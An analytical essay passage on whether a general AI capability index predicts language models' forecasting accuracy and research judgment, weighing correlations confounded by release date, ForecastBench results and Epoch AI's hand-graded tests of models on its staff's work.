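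That result is now mostly of historical interest, because the models date from 2024 or earlier. It also has the same weakness as the general factor, because a correlation with computing power is hard to tell apart from a correlation with release date. A chart in Kearns's thesis shows the computing power behind language models growing tenfold about every 1.2 years, so a model typically had almost 50 times as much as one released two years earlier.

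In the 2024 consistency study by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, error rates on MMLU had a correlation of 0.55 with Brier scores on questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 with Brier scores on questions from news articles.

How much of this would remain among models released at the same time depends on how strongly both measures follow release date. If each has a correlation of *d* with release date, signed so that newer is better, the correlation between them after controlling for date is:

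(*r* − *d*²) / (1 − *d*²)

| Correlation of each measure with date | Forecasting sites (*r* = 0.55) | News articles (*r* = 0.38) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | −0.22 |

The published correlations could therefore reflect a real link or almost none. No published study appears to have calculated the correlation between a general index and forecasting accuracy among models from the same period. A low correlation in such a study could be due to range restriction, since models from the same period differ less in capability.

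A few comparisons of individual models offer some evidence. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 four months apart in 2025. GPT-5 scores almost 14 points higher on the early version of Epoch AI's index, but the two models did about equally well on Karkar and Chopra's 150 forecasting questions. Neither model had access to news, and with so few questions, chance could easily hide a true gap of ten percentage points.

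ForecastBench's leaders in October 2025 add little evidence about whether the index includes judgment. The index puts o3, the best model on dataset questions, about eight points above GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 led on market questions, but largely by copying market prices.

The clearest evidence comes from running the same model with different amounts of reasoning, which keeps its size and release date fixed. In the index, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. Metaculus found that more reasoning improved forecasts in all eight pairs of bots it compared, which would happen by luck about one time in 256. More reasoning can therefore improve both benchmark scores and forecasts. This doesn't show that a model with a higher index score than a different model will also forecast better. More reasoning also doesn't always raise the index score, since GPT-5 scored 150.0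 at its medium setting and 149.6 at its high one.

### Judgment in real work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, which takes judgment beyond forecasting, such as deciding what to investigate and which findings matter. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, using the standards they apply to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on open-ended work.

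A capable model can still be a poor researcher. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It had the technical skill to set up and run the experiment, but not the judgment to notice that the result was an artefact of the text limit.

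A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested newer versions. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, but when Epoch AI graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

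The 17-point gap is evidence that the index misses something, but it's an imprecise estimate. The October test had only 11 tasks. If November's had as many, and the gap between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the true average could be from about 0 to 34 points. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which reports another test from the same month, instead ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance and chip design, though it describes the model as bad at software engineering. Fable 5.2's lead may therefore be specific to the kind of work Epoch AI does.

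The choice of tasks also makes the models look worse. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. That is reasonable for a test of what remains to be automated, but the finding that no model met the standard is less surprising as a result.

The habits Hong describes would matter in forecasting too. A forecaster who sticks with a first attempt won't adjust for later news, and one who prefers their own work will give too little weight to a better forecast from someone else. Nobody appears to have checked whether the models that show these habits most in research also forecast worst.

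### The case for using a general index anyway

An index can miss a lot and still be the best predictor available when a model comes out. It averages many tests, so their quirks partly cancel out. In Kearns's data, a model's scores on other tasks predicted its score on a new task far better than its size did.

Researchers already use general scores to predict more specific abilities. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting how well models perform as agents, carrying out tasks on their own. Some methods predict performance directly from computing power or release date, while others first estimate a general score from several benchmarks or from people's votes. The same comparison would be useful for models' forecasting ability, because a general score adds nothing if it predicts that ability no better than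 the release date does.

An index would also have to beat measures closer to forecasting, such as the check on conditional probabilities. In the consistency study, that check correlated more strongly with Brier scores than MMLU did. MMLU is a single test rather than an index, but the result is still a reason to doubt that the most general measure will be the best.

Much of the data for a direct test already exists. Epoch AI now displays ForecastBench results alongside its other benchmarks, with separate scores for dataset and market questions. Someone could correlate the index scores of models released within a few months of one another with their accuracy on dataset questions, which have no market price for a model to copy. If the index includes ForecastBench, it would have to be removed first, because otherwise the same forecasting results would count on both sides of the correlation.

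Until someone does this, the index is most useful before a model has a forecasting record, which takes at least 50 days on ForecastBench. An organisation that can't wait could reasonably use the index to rule out much weaker models. The index would be little help in choosing among the leaders, whose scores are often only a point or two apart, so the organisation would need to compare their forecasts instead.
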